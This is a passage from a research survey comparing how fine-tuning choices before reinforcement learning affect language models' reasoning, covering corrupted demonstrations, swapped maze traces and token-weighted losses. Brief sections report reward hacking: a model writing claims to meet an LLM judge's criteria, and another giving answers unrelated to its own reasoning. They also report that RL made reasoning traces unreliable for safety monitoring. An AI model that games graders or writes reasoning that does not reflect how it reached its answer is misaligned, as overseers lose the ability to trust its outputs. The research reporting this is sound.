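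| Calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Wrong operand | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 |

The researchers placed the error in either the first or the last equation and varied whether the final answer agreed with the reasoning. Some sets had wrong reasoning and the wrong answer it led to, some had wrong reasoning with the correct answer, and some had correct reasoning with a wrong answer. The share of damaged solutions ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. With one undamaged set, this made 361 configurations. For each one, they trained a copy of the model for four passes and then ran GRPO for 40,000 steps on undamaged problems, with groups of eight attempts.

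On pass@2, the paper's main measure, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.61% with undamaged solutions to 13.80% when every solution was damaged. After GRPO, the average at every level of damage was within half a point of the 60.71% reached with undamaged solutions, and the worst single run was only 1.83 points below that figure.

The worst checkpoint before RL scored 43.57 points below the undamaged one, so it solved about 0.04% of problems. At that rate, only about one group of eight attempts in 600 would contain a success, and RL should have struggled. The likely explanation is that this checkpoint could reason but reported the wrong result. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer did the most damage during SFT, and a student trained that way only has to relearn to copy its last result into the answer. Under Cen and colleagues' formula, a success on one problem then helps with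 all the others.

Even when every solution was damaged, much of the reasoning was still correct, because the program put only one error in each solution and left the rest of the text alone. If the error was in the last equation, every step before it was right. The arithmetic after an error was also correct, though it used the wrong number, so the student could still learn which quantities matter and how to combine them. These runs show that RL can correct a habit of making one mistake per solution, but not that the reasoning in demonstrations is unimportant.

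### Three-line examples with almost no reasoning

In a second experiment in the same paper, Misra and colleagues removed nearly all the reasoning. Each example asked for the sum of two random numbers and gave one line of working, such as "The sum of 26 and 760 is 786", between the usual markers. The wrong version replaced the sum with another random number, such as 26 for 655 + 115. They trained copies of the model on 8 to 256 of these examples, then ran the same GRPO on GSM8K.

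| Demonstrations before RL | Pass@2 after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full correct solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 correct three-line examples | 60.93% |
| 8 wrong three-line examples | 69.30% |
| Best set of correct three-line examples | 69.82% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns form from SFT and reasoning from RL. They suggest that full solutions did worse because long training on detailed solutions limits what the model explores during RL.

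Some of this difference may come from the grader, which accepted an answer only if it followed four hash signs at the end of the response. The model trained with RL alone formatted its solutions badly, so it may have lost marks on problems it had solved. With 32 attempts per problem it reached 80.1%, and no other starting point beat it by as much as 10 points. It could therefore usually produce an accepted answer within 32 attempts, but was unreliable on any one of them. Regrading the same responses with a more lenient program would show how much of the unreliability came from formatting. If most of it did, the lesson about form is true but modest, and a couple of worked examples in the prompt might have had the same effect.

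The runs on short examples and full solutions also differ in the amount of training. Training on eight short examples for four passes with a batch size of four takes eight updates, while training on the full set of 6,913 solutions takes roughly 6,900. Misra and colleagues did not train on just eight full solutions, so the advantage of the short examples could come from their content or from less SFT. *SPEAR* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. With Qwen3-4B on MATH, results after RL were best when 30% of the data went to SFT, and they declined as that share grew. But the rest of the data went to RL, so a larger share for SFT also left fewer problems for RL.

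The 69.30% figure is not robust. Eight wrong examples beat eight correct ones by more than 8 points, and it is hard to see why incorrect sums would work better. Sampling error on the 1,319 test problems is only about 1.3 points, which is too small to explain the gap. The result probably depends on which eight examples the program happened to generate, or on random variation in training. The broader pattern is more robust, because almost all the other sets of short examples beat every one of the 361 full-solution runs.

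It seems that SFT has to supply whatever the model lacks and RL is unlikely to find. On GSM8K, that may be little more than a format, because OLMo-2-1B could already solve 21.99% of the problems on a single attempt, so pretraining had taught it a good deal of grade-school reasoning. On harder tasks, SFT teaches more than form. Cen and colleagues' plain and BRIDGE traces for iGSM presumably taught the same answer format, so format cannot explain why BRIDGE led to much higher accuracy after RL.

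Misra and colleagues also found that every kind of SFT they tried was better than none, but this does not generalise either. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), SFT on reasoning traces before RL lowered a video question-answering model's scores on all three benchmarks by 2.9 to 6.9 points. The developers blame the low quality of the traces, although they did not compare them with better ones. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, was already strong before SFT, so it had less to gain from learning a format and more existing ability to lose.

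### Shuffled steps and wrong digits

"Form" can also mean how the steps of an argument follow from one another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this with 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged either the content of the steps or their arrangement, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result. To damage the arrangement, they shuffled steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other solutions, but left the final write-up after the reasoning unchanged.

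The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 56.7% before SFT and 66.3% after SFT on undamaged solutions.

| Change to the demonstrations | Light damage | Heavy damage | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| Reflection words removed | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
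| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with others | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

Training on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers gave 63.1%. Most of the 3.2-point loss came from AIME 2024, where the model solved three fewer problems out of only 30.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters far more than content. The heavy-damage column supports this conclusion, and so do the responses, which show that the models learned the phrases used in reflection without learning when to use them. After training on fully shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on replaced steps wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1.

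But content matters at some point, since accuracy fell to 2.7% when every digit was random. The drop may have been sudden because the correct digit remains the most likely one until every digit is random. When a program randomises 70% of the digits, the original digit still appears about 37% of the time and each of the other nine about 7% of the time, so a student can still learn the correct digit from these frequencies. On this view, the student tolerated the errors because they were inconsistent. The errors in Misra and colleagues' data followed regular patterns that a student can imitate, which may be why accuracy after SFT fell so much further in their experiment. *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), the published version of Li and colleagues' paper, no longer has the original subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

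None of these models went through RL, so the experiment cannot show whether the damage would last. The 361 runs on GSM8K give reason not to assume that it would. But Cai and colleagues found that RL could not repair the damage to a student model trained on demonstrations that belonged to other problems. Shuffled steps fall somewhere between these cases.

Some evidence suggests that imperfect solutions can help a later round of RL. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept solutions with wrong answers in the SFT data and developed a training method, GLOW, to make better use of them. Starting RL from a model trained with GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 72.82% to 76.47%. The researchers argue that the wrong solutions often contain valid steps and reduce overfitting. Like the backtracking experiments, this work concerns naturally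 occurring mistakes.

### When rewards are scarce or unreliable

Misra and colleagues trained with RL on thousands of problems with correct answers, which gave it many chances to undo bad habits. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that help and ran GRPO on mathematics problems in three settings.

- **Scarce data:** RL used only eight problems.
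- **Noisy rewards:** for 70% of the problems, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer.
- **Majority vote:** an attempt earned a reward for agreeing with the most common of 16 sampled answers, whether or not that answer was right.

The student was Llama3.2-3B, which had learned little in these settings. Rahman and colleagues started from both the original base model and a copy trained on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. They trained each on 43,500 problems, with either long reasoning traces followed by a solution or the solution alone. The standard instruction-tuned version served as a reference. The table summarises the improvement on test problems during RL.

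| Starting point | Eight problems | Majority vote | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned version | none | none | none |
| Base, solutions alone | none | none | none |
| Base, reasoning traces | modest | modest | none |
| Extra mathematics, solutions alone | little or none | little or none | modest |
| Extra mathematics, reasoning traces | largest | largest | largest |

The solutions alone were not enough, even though the problems were the same, which suggests that SFT supplied more than a format. The extra pretraining did not make up for the missing traces either, so the reasoning text a student is trained on before RL clearly can matter.

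The contrast is less stark than the paper's label "final solutions only" suggests, because the students in that group still saw some reasoning. The paper's printed example works through a limit calculation in five steps, leaving out the long, more exploratory text that came before it. This group also trained on far fewer tokens, about 0.27 billion compared with 1 billion. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with short worked solutions, and length may account for part of the difference.

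#### Measuring whether the reasoning supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues attribute their results to what they call reasoning faithfulness. To measure it, they asked OpenAI's o3 model whether the written steps in a response justified the final answer, regardless of whether that answer was correct. The model labeled each response aligned, partially aligned (with gaps or unsupported leaps) or misaligned. At each checkpoint, they graded 16 attempts at each of eight problems and computed the share with each label.

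Long reasoning traces raised the share of aligned responses, and extra mathematics raised it further. In an earlier comparison on eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often, which suggests that it was memorising them. Its attempts were also more varied than Qwen's, which is some evidence against accounts of coverage that consider only variety. However, variety among the aligned responses corresponded to how well the models generalised.

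The measure was checked against two other judge models on only 16 outputs from a single model. Agreement was reasonable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A more fundamental limit is that the judge reads only the text, and a response can contain a convincing justification that played no part in how the model reached its answer. The traces also changed the length and amount of training, not just faithfulness, so it is unclear which of these helped RL.

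These results and those of Misra and colleagues are compatible if the quality of demonstrations matters more when RL has less reliable feedback. The models and problems differ too much to be confident of this. Training the damaged GSM8K checkpoints with RL on eight problems, or with mostly wrong rewards, would test this directly.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired each problem with unrelated reasoning. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each demonstration contained the maze, a trace of A* search and a correct path. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. The trace records each cell that the search adds to the list or finishes with.

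In the swapped version, each maze kept its own correct path but got another maze's search trace. With 500,000 loop-free training mazes, models trained on swapped traces solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 10.0% for those trained on paths alone.

A program replayed each trace and marked it invalid at the first illegal operation. The table shows results before and after GRPO, with each model tested on the type of maze it had trained on. The last column covers only responses with a correct path.

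| Mazes | Traces in SFT | Correct paths | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Randomly placed walls | swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The researchers also swapped only some of the traces, using 50,000 mazes without loops. Here RL reversed the order of the checkpoints.

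| Share of traces swapped | Correct paths | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| One half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' result with mismatched traces. The results probably differ because Stechly and colleagues kept the correct path for each maze, so their students still had to read the problem to predict the answer.

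It is less clear why the swapped traces helped. A student trained on correct traces may come to rely on them, so that one error in thousands of tokens can make the path wrong, while a student trained on swapped traces has no reason to rely on them. But the student trained on swapped traces also did far better than one trained on paths alone, so the irrelevant text must have helped, perhaps by allowing more computation before the answer or by teaching general facts about mazes.

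The advantage did not carry over to a pretrained model. Stechly and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same three kinds of demonstration, with the traces written in English. All three versions solved at least 98% of mazes of the familiar type. On a different type, with long corridors, the model solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 78.2% after training on paths alone and 76.6% after training on swapped traces. Valid reasoning clearly helped this model generalise, and irrelevant reasoning was slightly worse than none, though the researchers call these results largely consistent with their other results. They did not run RL on this model.

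#### Can people rely on the reasoning after reinforcement learning?

The fall in trace validity from 81.1% to 43.4% is the most important result for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check its work. That student had seen only valid traces, and RML made it much better at finding paths while making its traces less valid. The reward depended only on the path, so nothing in training kept the steps valid. On mazes without loops, validity rose slightly under the same kind of reward, so RL does not always have this effect.

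Stechly and colleagues conclude that relying on written reasoning for safety monitoring seems unwise. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the same group argues against treating such text as a record of thought. Their evidence justifies caution, but their test was strict, because a single illegal operation made a long trace invalid even if the rest was informative. The swapped traces were also an extreme case that no developer would choose. A pretrained model writing in ordinary language may behave differently. Rahman and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning traces made the text support the answer more often during RL.

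Even so, they found a case in which RL led a model to give a final answer that contradicted its reasoning. Under majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to give the same answer to unrelated problems because the reward measured only whether its answers agreed.

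## Experiments on how well demonstrations fit the student

A correct, clearly written solution can still differ greatly from anything the student would write by itself. Researchers call this difference distribution mismatch. Several groups have tested whether it explains why good demonstrations can prepare a model badly for RL. Some changed who wrote the demonstrations or how many there were, while others kept the text and changed how strongly the student learned from each part.

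### Solutions the student cannot get through

Suppose a problem asks for the sum 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(99·100). A strong teacher rewrites each term 1/(n(n+1)) as 1/n − 1/(n+1), so almost everything cancels, leaving 99/100. After SFT on solutions like this, a small student may open with "Write each term as a difference", which is easy to copy, and then get the differences wrong.

SFT trained this student on the cancellation, but only after correct differences that the teacher had written. In RL the student continues its own text and rarely reaches the point where the cancellation would work, and RL cannot reinforce steps that never occur. A simpler method might have worked better, such as computing the first few partial sums (1/2, 2/3, 3/4) and spotting the pattern, but SFT has made the student less likely to start that way.

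Rare departures from the demonstrations also add up. If 2% of a student's steps are unlike anything in its demonstrations, 64% of its 50-step solutions will contain at least one such step.

### Rank reversals after identical RL

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the reversals they found between scores before and after RL to this mismatch. They used Qwen3-8B to write solutions to logic games and kept about 100,000 with the right final answer. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these solutions using different losses, then ran the same RL from each of the 19 checkpoints. The table shows some of the results as pass@1 percentages before and after RL.

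| Loss used in SFT | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 22.5 → 30.0 | 10.0 → 42.5 |
| SFT with a weak penalty for leaving the base model | 10.0 → 42.8 | – |
| SFT with a strong penalty for leaving the base model | 5.0 → 8.8 | – |
| SFT that skips tokens the student finds unlikely | 20.0 → 10.0 | 33.8 → 58.8 |
| PEAR, their own method | 20.0 → 45.0 | 32.5 → 63.8 |

With the smaller student, the weak penalty halved the SFT score but led to one of the best final results. The loss that skips unlikely tokens gave the smaller student a checkpoint that RL made worse, but with the larger student it came second only to PEAR. A developer therefore could not safely choose a loss for one model size based on results from another.

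The finer ordering is not reliable. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles and a sampling error of about 5 points. For two checkpoints, the reported pass@128 is lower than pass@8, which cannot happen if both come from the same attempts. The largest reversals are too big to result from this noise. But a second PEAR checkpoint for the 1.7B student, which the paper does not describe, fell from 32.5% to 22.5%, so PEAR's advantage also seems to depend on its settings.

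### Weighting tokens by what follows them

PEAR keeps every demonstration but gives each token a different weight in the loss. The weight comes from importance sampling, a way of using one distribution's samples to estimate an average over another. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the demonstrator and $\pi_\theta$ the student. For any quantity $f(y)$ that depends on a continuation $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\beta(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

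Now let $f(y)$ be 1 if the continuation ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The left side is then the chance that the student would succeed from this point, and the right side estimates it from text the demonstrator wrote. A single correct demonstration supplies one sample of that estimate. For the token at position $t$ in a solution of length $T$, it is

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid q, a_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(a_j \mid q, a_{<j})}$$

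where $\gamma$, set to 0.999, slightly reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. PEAR multiplies the ordinary loss at position $t$ by $G_t$. The product starts at the next token, so the weight depends on whether the student could carry on from here and not on how likely it finds the current token.

Suppose a solution has three tokens. The first names a method, the second applies it and the third gives the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights are as follows.

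| Token | Demonstrator's probability | Student's probability | Ratio | PEAR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Applies it | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gives the answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The student is as likely as the demonstrator to name this method, but it seldom applies it successfully. PEAR therefore gives the first token almost no weight, so SFT does not make the student more likely to start a solution it seldom finishes. A simpler scheme, one-step weighting, uses only each token's own ratio, so it would give the first token full weight.

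In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit these numbers heavily to keep training stable. No single ratio may fall below about 0.92 or rise above about 1.35, so the 0.05 in the example would become 0.85. Over a long solution, the product can still reach its own lower limit, but only after at least about 100 unfavourable tokens. As run, the method therefore responds more to long stretches of unlikely text than to one hard step.

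#### Results with PEAR

For the games in the next table, SFT used puzzles from SynLogic and RL used puzzles from Enigmata. All figures are accuracy after RL, in per cent.

| Qwen3 student | Games, no SFT | Games, SFT | Games, PEAR | Maths, SFT | Maths, one-step | Maths, PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 | 23 | 18 | 26 |
| 4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 | 39 | 38 | 44 |
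| 8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 36 | 30 | 41 |

The jump from 13.1% to 38.3% is unusually large, as most of the other gains are between 3 and 10 points. One-step weighting did worse than ordinary SFT for three of the four students, which supports the idea that what follows a token matters more than the token itself.

PEAR changed the model's parameters more than ordinary SFT did, which suggests that its low weights do not simply reduce training and leave more of the base model intact. RL then changed the parameters less after PEAR than after SFT. PEAR's updates were also closer in direction to GRPO's.

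However, PEAR also works well with a single weight per solution, so much of its benefit may come from favouring some demonstrations over others, which a developer could do by filtering the data. On SynLogic with the 1.7B student, the token-by-token version scored 45% after RL. Giving every token in a solution the same weight, based on how likely the student was to write the whole solution, scored 57.5%, and weighting blocks of eight tokens scored 68.8%. The PEAR paper attributes these differences to noise in long products of ratios.

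None of these experiments used rule-based traces. If a program that makes no random choices wrote the traces, each token's PEAR weight (before the limits are applied) would be the student's probability of writing the rest of the trace word for word. If the student gave each token a probability of 0.95, a token with 100 others after it would get a weight of about 0.006. Like the coverage measure, this weight leaves out correct solutions that are worded differently.

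PEAR would probably not help with guesses either. The bare Knights and Knaves trace described earlier makes the student predict "knave" before any text supports it. The text after "knave" is stock phrasing that the student soon learns to predict, so PEAR would leave most of the weight on the guess.

### Losses that preserve entropy

Other changes to the loss aim to stop SFT from making the student too certain. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CurioSFT, which trains the student to match both the demonstrated token and the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, with the copy's probabilities spread out by a higher sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, a 90-to-10 split between two tokens becomes 81 to 19, while a token with almost no probability still has almost none. CurioSFT raises the temperature mostly where the student is already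 unsure, which tends to be at words like "alternatively" rather than at numbers or names.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, varying only the loss function, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. The accuracy figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss used in SFT | Entropy after SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
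| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| GEM, which discourages overconfidence | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| Proximal SFT, which limits each change to the model | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT also finished about 2 points ahead of ordinary SFT with Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the table does not show that entropy was the reason. GEM had by far the highest entropy but came third, and proximal SFT finished 3 points above ordinary SFT with practically the same entropy. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), who introduced proximal SFT in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, credit its success in RL to higher entropy, which they observed throughout their own runs. "Entropy collapse" also describes this case poorly, because ordinary SFT doubled the base model's entropy from 0.15 to 0.31.

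In this comparison, accuracy after SFT predicts the final ranking almost perfectly, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The losses compared are all fairly mild, and the checkpoints lie within 3 points of one another before RL. Some of the losses that led to the reversals were much more extreme, such as one that ignored every token below a probability threshold. SFT scores may be a reliable guide to the final ranking only when the recipes are similar.

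### When a stronger teacher makes RL unstable

Changing the loss shows that the same text can prepare a student well or badly, but it doesn't show what text to write. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied which model wrote the demonstrations. It trained models to split each question into an ordered list of smaller ones, then search Wikipedia to answer it. One set of 4,500 demonstrations came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, filtered for correct answers. Another 4,500 came from a 3-billion-parameter "seed" model that had learned to plan through RL. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers after RL, averaged over seven benchmarks.

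| Student | 72B teacher | 3B seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 45.1%, RL often collapsed | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8%, RL often collapsed | 45.3% |

The differences in accuracy are small, and the scores for the two unstable students come from their best checkpoints before collapse. On one benchmark, Bamboogle, all three students did better with the larger teacher's demonstrations. The instability is the more important finding because the demonstrations were valid and the teacher was much stronger than the seed model.

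Qian and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch, in that the 72B model writes in ways that a small student cannot reliably reproduce. That is plausible, but they did not measure how probable either set of demonstrations was under the student models. The sets also differed in other ways. The seed model had been through RL with the same kind of reward that the students would later receive, so its solutions already had the structure that earns this reward. The researchers also selected its solutions for varied queries and a balance of short and long searches. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed in RL even without SFT, so the teacher may not be the main cause in its case.

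### Small students and long reasoning

Training on more demonstrations can also close the gap, because the student learns to write such text itself. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 correct mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1. These solutions are long and full of reflection. With 8,000 solutions, accuracy fell across all the model families. Gemma-3-1B dropped to about a quarter of its original score, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. With 32,000, the 14B model reached 66%. The two weakest students did not fully regain their original accuracy, even with all 220,000.

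The students seem to have learned to imitate the style of the demonstrations before they acquired the skill. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen responses containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%, and for the 1.5B and 3B models the reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. On plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy dropped by 30%. In one example, a 1.5B student repeats "wait", restates its equations and makes further mistakes. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* describes a similar dip and recovery for two small models on programming problems, though it covers only SFT.

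Luo and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned on 8,000 long solutions stayed below models without this SFT throughout RL, while those fine-tuned on 128,000 finished well above them. In another rank reversal, the 0.5B model fine-tuned on 128,000 solutions was worse than the 0.5B model without this SFT before RL, but overtook it during RL.

The number of training updates cannot explain the contrast, because the batch size grew with the dataset. The paper's settings imply about 4,000 updates for 8,000 examples and about 3,000 for 128,000. The length limit in RL may explain part of the contrast. SFT included solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, but RL cut attempts off at 8,192, so the most long-winded students probably lost rewards because they hit the limit.

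Cen and colleagues' 2,000 plain iGSM traces may likewise have been too few for the student to learn to produce such text, although 2,000 BRIDGE traces were enough.

### Letting the student write and the teacher correct

On-policy distillation removes one part of the mismatch, because the student trains on prefixes it wrote itself, mistakes included. The student writes an attempt and, at each position, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary SFT on solutions by the same teacher. The tasks were open-ended health and science questions, so the RL reward came from a language model that scored answers against a list of criteria. The teacher could see this list in both methods.

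With Qwen2.5-3B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, SFT and distillation produced checkpoints with similar scores, but the SFT checkpoint had much lower entropy and gained less from RL. Longer SFT also made the subsequent RL stall sooner, while longer distillation did not. For this student, though, the best runs from the two kinds of checkpoint reached similar scores on held-out questions. The next table gives held-out HealthBench scores from a stricter, independent judge, where 1 is a perfect answer.

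| Student | RL alone | SFT, then RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.567 | 0.527 → 0.612 | 0.495 → 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.513 → 0.607 | 0.582 → 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.602 | 0.471 → 0.526 | 0.501 → 0.634 |

For Llama, SFT was worse than going straight to RL. Across three test sets, distillation gave the better final score in all seven pairings of student and test. But the gain from RL, measured from the checkpoints where RL began, was larger after distillation in only four of the seven, so part of the advantage existed before RL.

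The two methods can also lead RL to different behaviour. On the science questions, keyword matching flagged phrases such as claims to meet the criteria in 75.2% of the SFT model's responses late in RL, compared with 1.7% of the distilled model's. Instructing the judge to ignore such claims lowered the SFT model's score from 0.830 to 0.404 but barely changed the distilled model's. A rising reward in RL does not always reflect a real improvement, at least when a language model gives the reward.

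Wang, Shi and colleagues warn that higher entropy does not by itself explain why distillation worked better. Their comparison also changes both who writes the prefixes and whether the student learns from one token or from the teacher's probabilities for up to 256 possible tokens at each position. Training the student on those probabilities over text the teacher wrote would separate the effects of these two changes.

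### Familiar text with something new in it

If closeness to the student were all that mattered, the best demonstrations would be the student's own attempts. But on average, SFT on unfiltered attempts teaches nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\big] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid q) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Training a student on all of its own attempts, in proportion to how often each occurs, leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible attempts must sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. The student can learn only if the demonstrations differ from what it already writes. Keeping only the correct attempts creates such a difference, but it adds no method the student did not already have.

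Training on filtered attempts can also make the student's outputs less varied. *POPE* (2026) describes a test in which a model received the openings of reference solutions to hard problems, completed them, and was then trained with SFT on only the correct completions. During the RL that followed, entropy collapsed, and the model solved clearly fewer hard problems than when it received the openings as hints during RL instead.

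Demonstrations give better results when they come from a model that resembles the student but has already been through RL. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) trained a model with RL, sampled solutions from it and used them for SFT on a fresh copy of the original model, a method they call re-distillation. With 1,000 such solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B outscored the far larger DeepSeek-V3-0324. On MATH, 500 solutions were enough to match the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Yao and colleagues had less success reusing solutions from a student that had been through SFT only.

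*Can 1K Fine‑Tuning Replace 100K RL Steps?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarises further experiments from the same work. On Knights and Knaves, students trained on short program-written traces did worse in RL than students trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, though all scored below 10% before RL. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' result on the same kind of puzzle, and the low starting scores support the suspicion that students barely learn the traces for these puzzles. The advantage of long solutions did not carry over to MATH. The re-distilled model improved most slowly in later RL, as expected if its demonstrations already contained most of what it could learn from RL.

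The seed model in *Plan Before Search* fits the same pattern, since it was small like its students but could plan. This suggests a practical recipe in which one small model is trained with RL and then produces demonstrations for others, although the first model still has to get through RL successfully.

The studies support different conclusions because they change different things.

| Study | What differs before RL | What stays the same |
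|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | loss | problems and solutions |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | loss | problems and solutions |
| Qian and colleagues | author of the solutions | number of solutions |
| Luo and colleagues | number of solutions | author |
| Chen, Gao and Wu | author and style of the solutions | student |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues | author of the prefixes, and loss | teacher |

Only the first two studies keep the text fixed, and they show that how well demonstrations fit a student depends partly on how the student learns from them. The studies that change the text are more relevant to the problem with rule-based traces, but none of them varies how closely the text matches what the student would write while keeping the reasoning steps the same.

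### Does variety help by itself?

Providing demonstrations in several styles, so that the student can use whichever suits it, may not solve the problem. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on general mathematical text combined with different proportions of question-and-answer datasets. RL then amplified one kind of output from the mixture and made the others disappear.

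A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a student writes 10% of its attempts in format X, which succeeds 60% of the time, and the rest in format Y, which succeeds 30% of the time. As in the parity task, each round of training on the correct attempts doubles the odds of X over Y. X makes up 64% of attempts after four rounds and 99% after ten, and accuracy rises from 33% to almost 60%. The initial variety was useful because it included the better format, though little of it remains by the end. Adding a third format that succeeds 20% of the time would not have helped.

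The calculation assumes that X is better on every problem. If some problems suit X and others suit Y, keeping both is worthwhile, provided the student can learn to tell the problems apart.

Randomness in individual words is even less useful. Wang, Gu and colleagues added a plain reward for entropy to SFT, which raised entropy without improving pass@32. Too much randomness can be as harmful as too little. When Qian and colleagues ran RL without SFT, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started with an entropy of about 0.06 and never learned to plan. Qwen3-4B-Base trained steadily for about 50 steps before its entropy jumped above 2.5, its output format broke down and the reward vanished.

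If variety helps mainly by including something that works, Yao and colleagues' larger sets of reasoning primitives may help for the same reason. One could test this directly by identifying which primitives a student still uses after RL, then training a fresh copy of the student on those alone.

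## Measurements before reinforcement learning that predict its result

A developer with ten starting checkpoints rarely has the budget to run RL from all of them, and usually picks the one with the highest accuracy after SFT. That would have been a bad choice in several of the experiments described so far. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues for judging a checkpoint by its potential for further training instead. Kang and colleagues made the largest attempt to measure that potential before RL.

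### Hundreds of models and a million GPU hours

Kang and colleagues trained three models with SFT and then GRPO, using different data for each.

| Model | Demonstrations | RL problems |
|---|---|---|
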